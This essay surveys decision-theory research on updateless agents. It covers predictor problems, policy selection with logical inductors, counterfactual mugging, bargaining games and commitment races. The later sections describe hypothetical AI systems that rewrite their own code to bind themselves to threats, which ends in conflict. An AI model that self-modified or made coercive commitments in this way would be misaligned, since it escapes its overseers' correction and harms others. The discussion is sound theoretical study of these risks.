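In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy argued that decision theorists go wrong by assuming that an agent knows how its predictor behaves, when a realistic agent has to learn this. An ordinary learning algorithm that faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly will come to one-box because one-boxing earns more money. Demski asked what would happen in a repeated version of ASP, with a predictor much slower than the agent. Kosoy answered that the agent will end up one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, but two-boxing if the predictor analyses the agent's source code and ignores those choices.

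Demski then supposed that the agent cares much less about later rounds than about the present one. To see how impatient the agent must be for two-boxing to be better, suppose that the predictor always expects it to repeat its last choice, and that a dollar in the next round is worth γ dollars now. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so two-boxing is better only if γ is less than 0.001, meaning that the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent now.

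Kosoy saw nothing wrong with two-boxing in such a case, because the agent prefers a small gain now to a large one later and gets what it prefers. Demski compared this to a known defect in some ways of discounting the future, which lead a person to make plans that she will later want to break. The impatient agent would like to take both boxes today and bind itself to one-box next time, but when next time comes, it will want both boxes again.

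He also changed the example so that impatience no longer mattered. In the new version, the agent and the predictor can read each other's source code and think for a while before the first round, so the predictor is likely to be right from the start. A recognisable one-boxer then gets the million in round one, so even an agent that cares only about that round would be better off as a one-boxer. So would an agent that expects never to meet another predictor. It has no future rewards to protect, so it two-boxes, and because the predictor can see this coming, the agent gets $1,000.

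Kosoy doubted that the predictor could be so much weaker than the agent and still be right in the first round, since the agent could work out the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but had no reason to. Demski's argument is stronger here, since the agent only wants money. Kosoy also asked how the agent would know that the predictor was reliable before they had played. If it had learned this from other predictors, it would also have learned that one-boxing makes them fill the box.

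Each of them conceded something. Demski accepted that an impatient agent should two-box if the predictor's first guess is random or fixed and only later guesses respond to what the agent does. Kosoy found it "sort of reasonable" that an agent might decide early in its deliberation, while a slower predictor could still follow it. In her version of this idea, the predictor simulates the agent and succeeds as long as the agent doesn't run any program that requires too much computation for the predictor to run as well. The agent can then learn from experience that it does best by cooperating and not running such programs.

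## Can the agent win by choosing its policy before it computes the prediction?

An agent that refuses to run programs that need a lot of computation gives up whatever it could have learned from them, but it may not have to. In the discussion of Slepnev's 2011 model, a commenter pointed out that the agent loses by using the long proof, not by finding it. The agent could think for as long as it liked if it first settled how it would respond to the prediction.

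The suggestion is that the agent first chooses a policy quickly, while it knows little, and that this policy then determines how it uses everything it computes later. If the first choice is quick enough, a weak predictor can repeat it. The difficulty is that the agent has to judge policies sensibly before it has worked out the prediction.

### Three versions of UDT

Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, chooses one response at a time. Let o be what the agent observes, U its payoff and π\* its policy. Then

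π\*(o) = the action a that maximises E(U | π\*(o) = a),

where E is the expected value according to the agent's original probabilities, which it never updates on o.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give an example in which this version fails to coordinate with itself. An agent presses a red or a green button. The experimenter erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second time, and asks it to press again. The agent gets $10 if it pressed green both times, $5 if it pressed red both times, and nothing if it pressed different colours. Suppose it gives probability r to the other press being red, whatever it presses now. The expected payoff is then 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) dollars for green, so it presses red if r is above two thirds. If r is above two thirds at both presses, the agent presses red twice and gets $5 instead of $10.

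Dai corrected the fault in UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies:

π\* = the policy π that maximises E(U | π\* = π).

"Green both times" is now one of the options, and the agent chooses it.

UDT 1.1 doesn't help in ASP. Its policies are tables that give an action for each observation, but the agent computes the prediction instead of observing it. The agent may therefore already know what is in the box by the time it compares the policy of one-boxing with the policy of two-boxing.

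A table also leaves out how easy a program is to predict, which matters to the predictor and can differ greatly between two programs with the same table. Dai was already considering this in January 2011, in notes he later published as *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*. His example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. One UDT agent has 10^100 steps to decide, and the other has 3^^^3. While working out the consequences of its two options, the second agent is likely to simulate the first by accident, and once it knows the first agent's move, it defects. Dai called this the problem of unintentional simulation. He also wrote that the predictability of a computation can matter as much as the decision it produces. He thought UDT 1 seemed to spend too long thinking in both his own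 example and Drescher's problem, but he wasn't sure that it failed for the same reason.

Dai's proposal, UDT 2, changes policies from tables to programs and lets the agent decide how long to look for the best policy before it starts following one. He didn't define the theory precisely enough for anyone to prove much about it.

### Mennen's early choice

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm for ASP in which the agent first makes a choice using a calculation simple enough for the predictor to repeat. The predictor can therefore respond to the result, and the agent can take this into account.

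Readers raised two objections. One concerns a problem in which the agent has to report its simulation of the predictor as part of its output, so it can't settle the whole output early. Mennen replied that the agent could look early on for ways to divide its output into pieces, then choose its boxes immediately and leave the report for later. The agent would need rules for which divisions to consider and how much computation to spend on each piece. It might also have to prove in advance that it would report the simulation correctly, and it is hard for an agent to prove things about its own later reasoning. Mennen suggested giving the simulation to a subroutine that was easier to reason about. The objection didn't alarm him, because he had intended the algorithm as a minimal solution and not a general one.

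The other objection concerns a case where the agent can't get the money unless it enters a number that only a full simulation of the predictor would reveal. The agent then has to know the prediction before it can do anything useful. Mennen had no good answer to this.

A reader also doubted that the algorithm would always one-box when the predictor had stronger axioms than the agent. If the agent is almost certain that it will one-box, then when it supposes that it two-boxes, it might explain this surprising choice by concluding that the predictor's axioms are inconsistent. A predictor with inconsistent axioms could have proved anything, so it could have filled the box for a two-boxer. Mennen had no proof that this wouldn't happen. He thought the algorithm might behave well only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, but this lack of trust would be very bad for the agent in problems that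 require a series of decisions.

### Probabilities for mathematical statements

An agent that chooses early needs probabilities for facts it hasn't computed. The usual theory of probability doesn't provide them, because it gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what the agent knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how to build a logical inductor, the kind of algorithm that serves as the predictor in Taylor's version of ASP. A logical inductor gives a probability to every statement in a formal language such as that of PA, including statements about the outputs of long computations and about its own probabilities.

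A logical inductor works like a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The traders are computer programs with limited running time. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose a series of long-running programs all return 1, but the price of "the next program returns 1" stays at 50 cents. A simple trader could exploit the pattern by buying a share every time, and its profits would grow without limit. So the prices must eventually follow the pattern, even if the programs take far too long to run.

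Demski and colleagues relate this to an older standard of rationality, under which a bookmaker who knows only what a person knows should not be able to offer her a set of bets that she will accept and that is certain to lose her money. With mathematical facts, it isn't clear what either of them knows, since some consequences of their beliefs are easier to work out than others. Logical induction therefore requires only that a person's beliefs not be *easy* to exploit.

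Stronger axioms and more computation are separate advantages in LaVictoire's models, but they merge with logical inductors, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. In the resulting version of ASP, the agent can compute P_n, the inductor's probabilities after n stages, while the predictor can only compute P_g(n), where g(n) is smaller than n. The predictor might fill the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. As in Taylor's version, the predictor eventually learns to forecast an agent that settles on one action.

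### Why maximising at the end fails

An agent that uses a logical inductor in the obvious way runs it to stage n, estimates the payoff of each action on the supposition that it takes that action, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. By stage n, the agent has computed the predictor's probabilities, so it two-boxes for the same reason as Drescher's agent.

Experience doesn't correct this unless the agent tries actions it thinks are bad. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why with a choice between $5 and $10. Suppose a trader that owns most of the market's wealth bets that taking the $10 would turn out badly, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. The agent believes the market and takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet next time. This is the probabilistic version of a spurious proof. The usual remedy is exploration,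 in which the agent takes each action at random a small fraction of the time.

Random exploration solves the choice between $5 and $10, but in ASP the agent learns the wrong policy from it. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) attributes this to the predictor being too weak to foresee the rare experiments. The agent therefore only tests actions the predictor doesn't expect, although the million depends on what the predictor expects. Suppose the agent one-boxes 99% of the time. The predictor confidently expects one-boxing and fills the box every time. When the agent experiments with two-boxing, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it learns to two-box more often. Eventually the predictor notices and starts to leave the box empty. Experiments with one-boxing now earn nothing, while two-boxing earns $1,000, so the agent has no reason to go back.

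*Asymptotic Decision Theory* describes an agent that experiments on models of the world instead. Each model, called an embedder, takes a strategy and returns what would happen to an agent that followed it. In a correct embedder for ASP, the strategy determines both the agent's action and the prediction, so "always one-box" returns $1,000,000 and "always two-box" returns $1,000. The agent starts with a list of embedders and discards any whose results for its own strategy don't match the payoffs it actually receives. It then picks the remaining embedder whose best strategy returns the highest payoff, and follows that strategy. If the agent receives less than the embedder returned, that embedder is less likely to pass the test next time.

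The agent will learn to one-box in ASP if it learns to use the correct embedder. But the method fails if the list of embedders is infinite. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, and for every number k the list includes the hypothesis that the first k presses give shocks and all later presses give rewards. However many shocks the agent has had, some hypothesis on the list predicts that the next press will give a reward, so the agent keeps pressing. The theory also treats each choice separately, and an agent following it doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging. In September 2018 it was an open question whether the theory does as well as its surviving embedders predict. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, published the following month, proves that it does under several extra conditions.

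Nesov's complaint about taking the agent's influence on the world as given applies here too. Someone has to add to the list an embedder in which the prediction changes with the strategy, and working out that the prediction does change is a large part of the problem.

### Policy selection

Demski proposed a simpler idea in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski 2017). The agent uses a single logical inductor twice, once at an early stage and once at a late one.

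1. It runs the inductor to stage f(n), where f(n) is far smaller than n. Demski's example is f(n) = log n.
2. For each policy on a finite list, it uses P_f(n) to estimate the payoff it would get if it selected that policy. It selects the policy with the highest estimate, except on rare occasions when it selects one at random.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n and gives P_n to the selected policy, which returns an action.

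A policy here is a program that takes all the probabilities at stage n as its input. "One-box, whatever the probabilities are" is a policy. So is "take the action with the highest expected payoff according to P_n", and an agent that selects this policy behaves exactly like one that maximises expected payoff at the end. Choosing a policy early therefore doesn't stop the agent from thinking for longer, because it can select a policy of doing so wherever that helps. With a suitable policy, the agent could even handle the case that Mennen couldn't solve, by using the simulation as a key and ignoring it when choosing boxes.

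The estimate in step 2 has a slightly odd form. Write m for f(n). The agent selects the policy p that maximises

E_m(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p).

The agent considers an unspecified problem x with the same early stage as its own, because the early market only has prices for fairly short statements and a statement that mentions n itself may be too long. For instance, if f(n) is the whole-number part of log₂ n, every n from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 has early stage 20, and the agent estimates how a policy would do in a problem from that range. It loses little by this, because the policy can still depend on the real n later.

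The list of policies has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it can't grow too fast. If many new policies joined at once, the market would have poor estimates for most of them, and the policy with the highest estimate would usually be one whose estimate was too high. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can find all the policies with estimates near the top and bet against the whole group. The trader would make money as long as the overestimates continued, which forces the prices to correct them. Demski thought it quite likely that some rate of growth would work, but didn't calculate one.

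The random choices in step 2 differ from ordinary exploration in that they are unpredictable at stage f(n), but anyone who runs the inductor for longer can predict them. Demski had described this difference about five weeks earlier in *Predictable Exploration*. The unpredictability at stage f(n) keeps the agent's estimates reliable. When the agent experiments with a policy of one-boxing, the predictor predicts the experiment and fills the box, so the agent learns that being *expected* to one-box is worth a million dollars.

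### An example with numbers

Let n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Let f(n) = log₂ n = 20, and let the predictor's stage be g(n) = √n = 1,024. Suppose the inductor already has sensible beliefs at stage 20, although nothing guarantees this for any particular stage.

At stage 20 the agent doesn't know what the predictor's probabilities will be at stage 1,024, but it expects them to depend on the policy it selects now. One-boxing makes a full box likely and two-boxing makes an empty box likely, so it selects one-boxing. The predictor has time to repeat these 20 stages, finds that the agent has selected one-boxing, and fills the box. The agent then continues to stage 1,048,576, passing stage 1,024 on the way and learning that the box is full. It could now take both boxes and get an extra $1,000, but its policy is to take one, and it gets $1,000,000.

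The predictor's 1,024 stages include the 20 that the agent needs to select its policy, but those 20 don't include the predictor's forecast. This containment is what matters, even though the predictor finishes before the agent starts.

If the predictor could reach only stage 10, the agent would already have computed the forecast by stage 20. The box's contents would then be the same under every policy, so the policies that two-box would look $1,000 better. The agent would two-box every time, and a predictor that had learned this from earlier problems would leave the box empty. Policy selection therefore needs f(n) to be well below g(n), so that the predictor has time to repeat the selection.

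The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. Suppose it fills the box whenever it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%. An agent that one-boxes with probability q, slightly above 0.95, finds the box full every time and sometimes takes the extra $1,000 as well. It earns

1,000,000 + 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average,

which is about $1,000,050. This is $50 more than it would get by always one-boxing. But if the predictor's estimate falls just below 95%, the agent loses the million, so the extra $50 is worth having only if the chance of this is less than 1 in 20,000.

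Now suppose that the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, putting in $950,000 if it gives one-boxing a probability of 95%. An agent that one-boxes with probability q then earns

1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q) = 1,000 + 999,000q dollars on average.

This is highest when q is 1, so the agent should always one-box. At q = 0.95 it would earn only $950,050.

Demski's algorithm also works on problems that don't involve boxes. It takes $10 over $5, and it resists a trick called XOR blackmail, in which an accurate predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has struck the agent's property, or the agent will pay when it gets the letter. If the agent's policy is to pay, it gets the letter and loses money whenever there is no disaster. If its policy is to refuse, it gets the letter only when there has been a disaster. The policy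 doesn't change the chance of a disaster, so the agent chooses to refuse.

### Why shorter proof searches don't do the same job

Proof-based agents could try the same trick by choosing a policy after a short search. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* considers a predictor that reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and an agent that reasons in PA with much more time. If the agent used only a small part of its time, it could reason, "If I one-box now, there is a short proof that I do, the predictor will find it, and I will get the million." It wouldn't need to know that the predictor's axioms are sound. But an agent that always stopped this early would do badly on problems where longer thought is useful.

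To stop its search early only when that is the better option, the agent has to compare stopping with continuing. The search must be short enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could follow an immediate decision. It must also be long enough for the agent to check that the predictor won't prove anything false in the time the predictor has, since otherwise the agent can't rule out getting the money from both boxes. According to the comment, probably no search length meets both conditions, because of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. A logical inductor can learn to trust the predictor from its track record without proving it sound, so there is probably a period when the inductor trusts the predictor but hasn't yet computed the prediction.

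This also suggests a different way to understand an agent's question about what would happen if it acted differently. Someone outside the problem can put in various agents and see how each one does. From the agent's position at stage n, the box is simply full or empty, but at stage 20 the agent can still see how the contents depend on its policy, much as the outsider does. Demski notes that every earlier stage gives a different picture of this dependence, and that nothing singles out one of them as correct.

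### How early should the agent choose?

Demski himself called policy selection "a dirty trick" because its success depends on the function f, and the method provides no way to choose f. The agent has to select its policy after its beliefs become sensible but before it learns anything it would do better to ignore.

The main worry is the agent's early beliefs. Logical induction guarantees good probabilities only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues warn that the early ones can be almost anything. Suppose an inductor needs 40 stages before it can judge policies sensibly. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent reaches that point when n is 2⁴⁰, about 1.1 trillion. With f(n) = √n, it does so when n is 1,600. But in the example above, √n is also the predictor's stage, so an agent using this f would know the forecast when it chose its policy and would two-box. Demski's claims concern only what the agent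 does as n grows without limit, and a slow f delays the good behaviour as well as the agent's knowledge.

Counterfactual mugging shows the trade-off in another form if a mathematical fact, such as whether a certain distant digit of π is odd, replaces the predictor's coin toss. The predictor asks for the $100 if the digit is odd, as it did for heads, and an even digit counts as tails. As with the coin, paying is the better policy while the agent gives each possibility probability ½. So the agent pays if it selects its policy before it can compute the digit, even though it later learns that the digit is odd and that a reward was never possible. If the market at stage f(n) can compute the digit, the agent refuses.

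A slower f makes the agent pay in muggings that depend on digits that are easier to compute. If f is slow enough, the agent would also pay when the "coin" is whether 7 × 8 is 54. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier coins has to take sillier possibilities seriously. Stuart Armstrong asked in a comment whether the agent could look for muggings and ASPs at the start, and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them.

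In ASP, an agent with a policy of ignoring the prediction ends up richer itself. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that hands over the $100 gets nothing back, and the gain goes to a version of itself that it now knows to be impossible. *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) calls problems like ASP "all-upside" and problems like counterfactual mugging "mixed-upside". It suggests that a theory could give strong guarantees for all-upside problems and handle the rest with a compromise such as policy selection. One commenter on LessWrong would go further and have agents ignore observations when that benefits them, but always update on computations, so that they never have a reason to avoid clear thinking. He accepted that such an agent would lose money in muggings based on mathematical facts, but thought these would be rare. The agent would presumably lose in ASP too, because the harmful knowledge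 there comes from a computation.

Richard Ngo suggested that the agent first run the inductor to stage f(f(n)), use those beliefs to decide how to choose the policy with P_f(n), and only then continue to n. In the example with n = 1,048,576, f(f(n)) is log₂ 20, or about 4, so the agent's beliefs at stage 4 would determine how it used its beliefs at stage 20. Demski thought it would be better in principle to follow human intuitions about which facts an agent should ignore. An agent might hand control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate if it ignores too little.

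Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on a related theory, replied to Ngo that extra levels help in particular cases and that he and Demski had tried some. But each level that protects the agent from harmful knowledge also gives more power to a less informed chooser, and someone still has to decide how fast f should grow. Soto argued that no general solution is possible. A market state is "too early" if it has learned too little and too late if it has learned too much, so to pick the right one the agent would already have to know which information it should use. It could know this only if it had thought about everything or was lucky in its starting beliefs. He concluded that one has to look at what humans believe and at the problems agents really face. His argument is convincing against a single f that suits every possible problem, but one f might still work well in the problems an agent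 is likely to meet.

Even with a good f, the agent must keep the policy it selects. That policy may search for better policies and imitate them, but the algorithm doesn't require this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to abandon its earlier choices, and he doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

Policy selection also fails to solve Troll Bridge, in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as an experiment but lets it cross safely otherwise. Demski sketched a proof that the agent will eventually refuse to cross except in experiments, however slowly f grows. He hadn't checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it.

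### Being updateless about computations

A more principled theory would treat the results of computations as UDT treats observations. The agent would judge every policy by its original beliefs, so it would never need to pick a stage at which to stop learning. However, a logical inductor's original beliefs are too poor to judge policies by.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to make an agent updateless with a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that never sees any theorems. Such an inductor is uncertain about which axioms are true, but this turned out to be different from being uncertain about what a particular computation will return. The agent needs the second kind of uncertainty to ignore a prediction it could compute.

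Demski and colleagues describe what a good solution would look like by changing counterfactual mugging. Their predictor tosses a biased coin, asks for $10 on heads, and may pay $100 on tails. The agent knows only that every bias was equally likely to begin with, but it sees some practice tosses first. In one version, the predictor considers what the agent would have done after seeing the same practice tosses. The agent should then use them. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of heads is below 10/11, since

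100(1 − h) > 10h when h < 10/11.

After nine heads in nine practice tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is exactly 10/11. After ten heads in ten, it is 11/12, and the agent should refuse to pay. In the other version, the predictor pays out with a probability equal to the agent's average chance of paying across all the practice results it might have seen. The agent should then always pay, even after ten heads, because its willingness to pay in that case also raises its chance of a reward in all the others.

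UDT 1.1 gets both versions right. It acts on the evidence when the predictor does, and ignores it when the predictor does. To see why, let φ be the statement that the agent follows a certain policy, and let the o's be the different things it might observe. Then

E(U | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) E(U | φ, o), where the sum runs over every o.

If the agent's action after one observation has almost no effect on the probabilities p(o | φ) or on the payoffs after other observations, the agent can ignore the rest of the sum and behave as if it had updated. In an ordinary arithmetic problem, an agent that was updateless about computations would therefore use the result of a calculation like anyone else. In ASP, its response to the computed prediction affects how likely each prediction was, so it would have a reason not to treat the prediction as settled. Nobody would need to choose f for this agent, and poor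 early beliefs would do less damage, since it would act on better information whenever that was to its advantage.

Demski and colleagues don't know how to build one. It isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking, because thinking changes many of its beliefs at once. They propose treating the agent's complete list of probabilities as the observation, but a statement containing the whole list is far longer than any statement on it, so the inductor has no probability for it. Policy selection avoids this difficulty by comparing a short list of programs. Sam Eisenstat found a way to extend a logical inductor's probabilities to these very long statements, so each change of belief becomes an ordinary update on an observation. The agent would still need sensible beliefs about the consequences of its responses to such observations. Demski and colleagues list conditions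 that they think may be enough, but they have no proof. They also say the version of UDT that Soto and Demski worked out in 2023 "is not a very good one".

Some recent work gives up the aim of never updating. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page, last edited by Demski in May 2026, describes theories that let some of an agent's probabilities change without updating fully on the evidence. Its most recent entry is Demski's November 2025 proposal, "Geometric UDT". The motive for this work is that an agent that always consults its original beliefs "in some senses, does not learn".

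Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes that an updateless agent has to be ignorant. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he argued that for such an agent, learning just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can make its later actions depend on what it finds out. But it does so only where its original beliefs favour this, and if those beliefs are bad enough, they may lead it to ignore the evidence that would have corrected them.

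## What happens when two agents both try to commit first?

The predictor in ASP has nothing to gain from her forecast, so she doesn't resist an agent that commits to one-boxing early enough. An opponent who wants some of the money for herself may try to commit to a policy before the agent does.

### The number-writing game

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe such an opponent in a version of the bargaining game from Slepnev's list. A human and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. As before, each gets that many dollars unless the total exceeds 10, in which case both get nothing. The human doesn't know exactly how UDT works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and relies on it to write 1. The agent does write 1, and she gets $9.

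Like LaVictoire's agent, this one looks for proofs of the highest payoffs first. Once it works out that the human writes 9, it can prove that it earns $1 by writing 1 and nothing by writing any other number. The human has a good reason not to ask for the whole $10, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and might as well write 10 too.

The agent does badly because its number depends on hers. If she writes any number m from 1 to 9, the agent writes 10 − m, so she can pick the split she likes best. She would choose differently if she knew the agent followed another rule.

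| Agent's rule | Human's best number | Human gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write whatever pays most, given her number | 9 | $9 | $1 |
| Always write 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 |
| Always write 9 | 1 | $1 | $9 |

As in ASP, a better rule helps the agent only if she knows about it. Suppose she recognises the rule with probability c and otherwise writes 9. Always writing 5 earns the agent an average of 5c dollars, which is more than the $1 it gets by giving way if c is above 1/5. Always writing 9 earns an average of 9c dollars, so it earns more than always writing 5 at the same c, and it beats giving way if c is above 1/9.

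### The prisoner's dilemma variant

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gram_Stone, 2015) reduces the limit from 10 to 3 and compares the game to a prisoner's dilemma, with writing 1 as cooperating and writing 2 as defecting. Player A knows only that player B is an excellent predictor.

| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A writes 1 | $1 each | $1 for A, $2 for B |
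| A writes 2 | $2 for A, $1 for B | Nothing for either |

A expects B to foresee whatever A does and respond in the way that pays B most. So A defects, B cooperates, and B again gets less despite being the better predictor. This can happen even if B predicts imperfectly. If B foresees a defection with probability p and otherwise defects too, defecting is worth 2p dollars to A, while cooperating is worth $1 for certain, so A should defect whenever p is above 1/2. In the larger game, writing 9 is worth 9p dollars, which is better than a certain $1 whenever p is above 1/9.

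One reader pointed out that this game is more like Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, but here the best response to a defection is to cooperate. Another reader remarked that a person who plays Chicken against God will win, because God knows that she won't swerve. A rock resting on the accelerator would win too, though someone objected that a rock has nothing to lose.

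Other readers disagreed about what gives A the advantage. One argued that A predicts B just as accurately as B predicts A, so the only difference is that B reacts to A. Slepnev answered that the two players predict each other in different ways, which his 2011 model makes exact. B learns A's number by simulating A, while A knows a general fact about how B will respond to any number. A can use that fact to choose among outcomes, but once B knows A's number, it can only choose the best response to it.

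Another reader compared A's predictability to a binding commitment, since both reduce the number of things the other player thinks A might do. The economist Thomas Schelling had shown that people often gain by visibly giving up options. A human who writes down 9, shows the paper to her opponent and leaves the room gets the same result without a predictor.

### When both players write 9

One reader of Gram_Stone's post asked why the UDT agent couldn't rewrite itself to always write 9. If it can, so can an opponent of the same kind. Suppose two agents each know the other is a powerful predictor and expect it to give way. Both write 9, the total is 18, and both get nothing. Either could have got $1 by writing 1 instead.

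This can happen often even if both players understand the danger. Suppose they consider writing only 1 or 9, and neither can foresee the other's choice. If the other player writes 9 with probability x, writing 9 earns 9(1 − x) dollars on average and writing 1 earns $1, so the two are equally good when x is 8/9. If both players write 9 with this probability, neither can do better by changing, but they both get nothing in 64 of 81 games (79%). Each earns $1 on average, although they could have had $5 each. In the smaller game, x is one half and they clash a quarter of the time.

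An agent could try to avoid the clash by checking whether its opponent has committed to 9, and giving way only if it has. But an opponent who knew this would commit to 9. If the agent never gives way, it gets nothing against anyone who has already committed. Slepnev concluded that no player is best at games with several players, because the best way to play depends on who the others are. Demski agreed but was still dissatisfied. A lone agent may also be unsure which world it is in, but it can choose the best policy given its beliefs. He knew of no equally satisfying account for two agents trying to predict each other.

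### The race to decide on less information

Demski came to think that this counts against the whole idea of UDT. An updateless agent wants to decide how to use a piece of information before looking at it. This works well against opponents who make the best response to whatever they learn, because the agent can bully them in a game like Chicken, or make itself impossible to bully. It therefore wants the option of moving first in every game, though it can still choose to wait.

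The agent also wants to know how the other player's behaviour depends on its own, so that it can pick the policy with the best effect. But if the other player is updateless too, the agent may discover a commitment that it can only give in to or fight. Each of them does better by committing before examining the other. Demski describes this as "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

An agent that tries to commit earlier also faces a harder decision, with less time to make it. In the number-writing game, there are 11 numbers to choose from, but 11¹¹ rules (about 285 billion) for responding to the other player's number. The number of possible rules for responding to the other player's rule has about 297 billion digits. The agent has to choose among these rules in a way simple enough for its opponent to foresee.

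UDT 1.1 solves the problem of the red and green buttons because the agent makes both presses from the same original beliefs. Two separate agents may have started with quite different beliefs, and if they refuse to learn, experience can't bring those beliefs closer together. Demski suspects that players can reach a good arrangement only by learning, either from real games or from games they imagine playing. But learning doesn't guarantee a good arrangement, because the folk theorem for repeated games implies that rational players can also settle into very bad ones.

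### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the danger more generally, for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough reason to worry about their reputation. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control what the others do. Each therefore wants to commit as soon as possible, though they would all be better off if they first learned more about the world and each other.

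According to Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses, rather than on clock time. An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows how this can differ from the order of events. A researcher copies an agent's original source code. She can then release a virus that will cost her and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the agent will pay. After she copies the code but before she decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. She can foresee this rewrite from the original code, so it still protects the agent.

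A CDT agent doesn't take this chance, because it thinks the researcher's forecast doesn't depend on what it does now. If it is sure she expects it to pay, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A UDT agent refuses to pay, and the researcher leaves it alone.

The worst outcomes occur when two agents commit without knowing about each other. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences that each think briefly about commitment races and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split with the largest product of the two gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. They meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

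Both standards are reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose that A and B can share $10, but B can take at most $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent 62.5% of its maximum, which is $6.25 for A and $3.75 for B. If A insists on $6.25 and B insists on $5, their demands total $11.25, which is more than the $10 available.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could fail to see this coming, because the pressure to commit early acts on them before they have become wise enough. He answers the objection that people seldom carry out terrible threats by saying that a machine could bind itself by altering its code, which people can't do, and might have less to fear from retaliation. He wasn't certain that the problem was big. He also admits that he once resolved to be updateless, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

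### What an agent gives up by learning

Martín Soto describes the underlying choice as a trade-off between learning and protection from exploitation. Suppose a player in Chicken plans to be aggressive only if the other player isn't. The plan rules out a crash, but it also lets the other player win by being aggressive. In general, an agent that bases its action on what another agent does gives the other some power over that action. Avoiding looking at the other's move may not prevent this, because the agent can work out the likely move just by thinking about it. An agent that notices this may commit before it thinks any further.

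Such a commitment is a bet on the agent's early beliefs. The agent does well if the other player turns out to be timid and very badly otherwise. Soto compares updateless agents to gamblers who always choose the bet with the highest expected winnings and eventually go broke, while more cautious gamblers survive. But he points out that agents who keep learning may lose most of what they have to others who exploit them, so he doesn't claim to know which kind would do better in the long run.

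One reader didn't see how updateless agents could race at all, since their programs already determine what they will do, and an agent that calculates for longer only takes longer to discover its decision. Soto answered that neither agent knows the result in advance. While still thinking, each may believe that its next step will affect what the other does, which is enough to start a race.

Soto also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid such conflicts. He argues that more intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be like playing the copy, since both sides get better at finding agreements and also at finding ways to take a little more. So intelligence alone might not be enough to avoid conflict, though finding agreements could still be the easier skill to improve.

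In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that an agent could resist this kind of pressure by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the method could prevent disaster when the two sides' commitments overlap slightly. In the number-writing game, two players who follow the original advice may both commit to 9.

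### Committing conditionally

An agent can make its commitment depend on the other side's. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives the example of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player has committed to the same strategy. This works only if each side can verify the other's commitment in time, for instance by reading its source code. DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If verifying a commitment takes a while, both may bind their successors before either learns that the other has.

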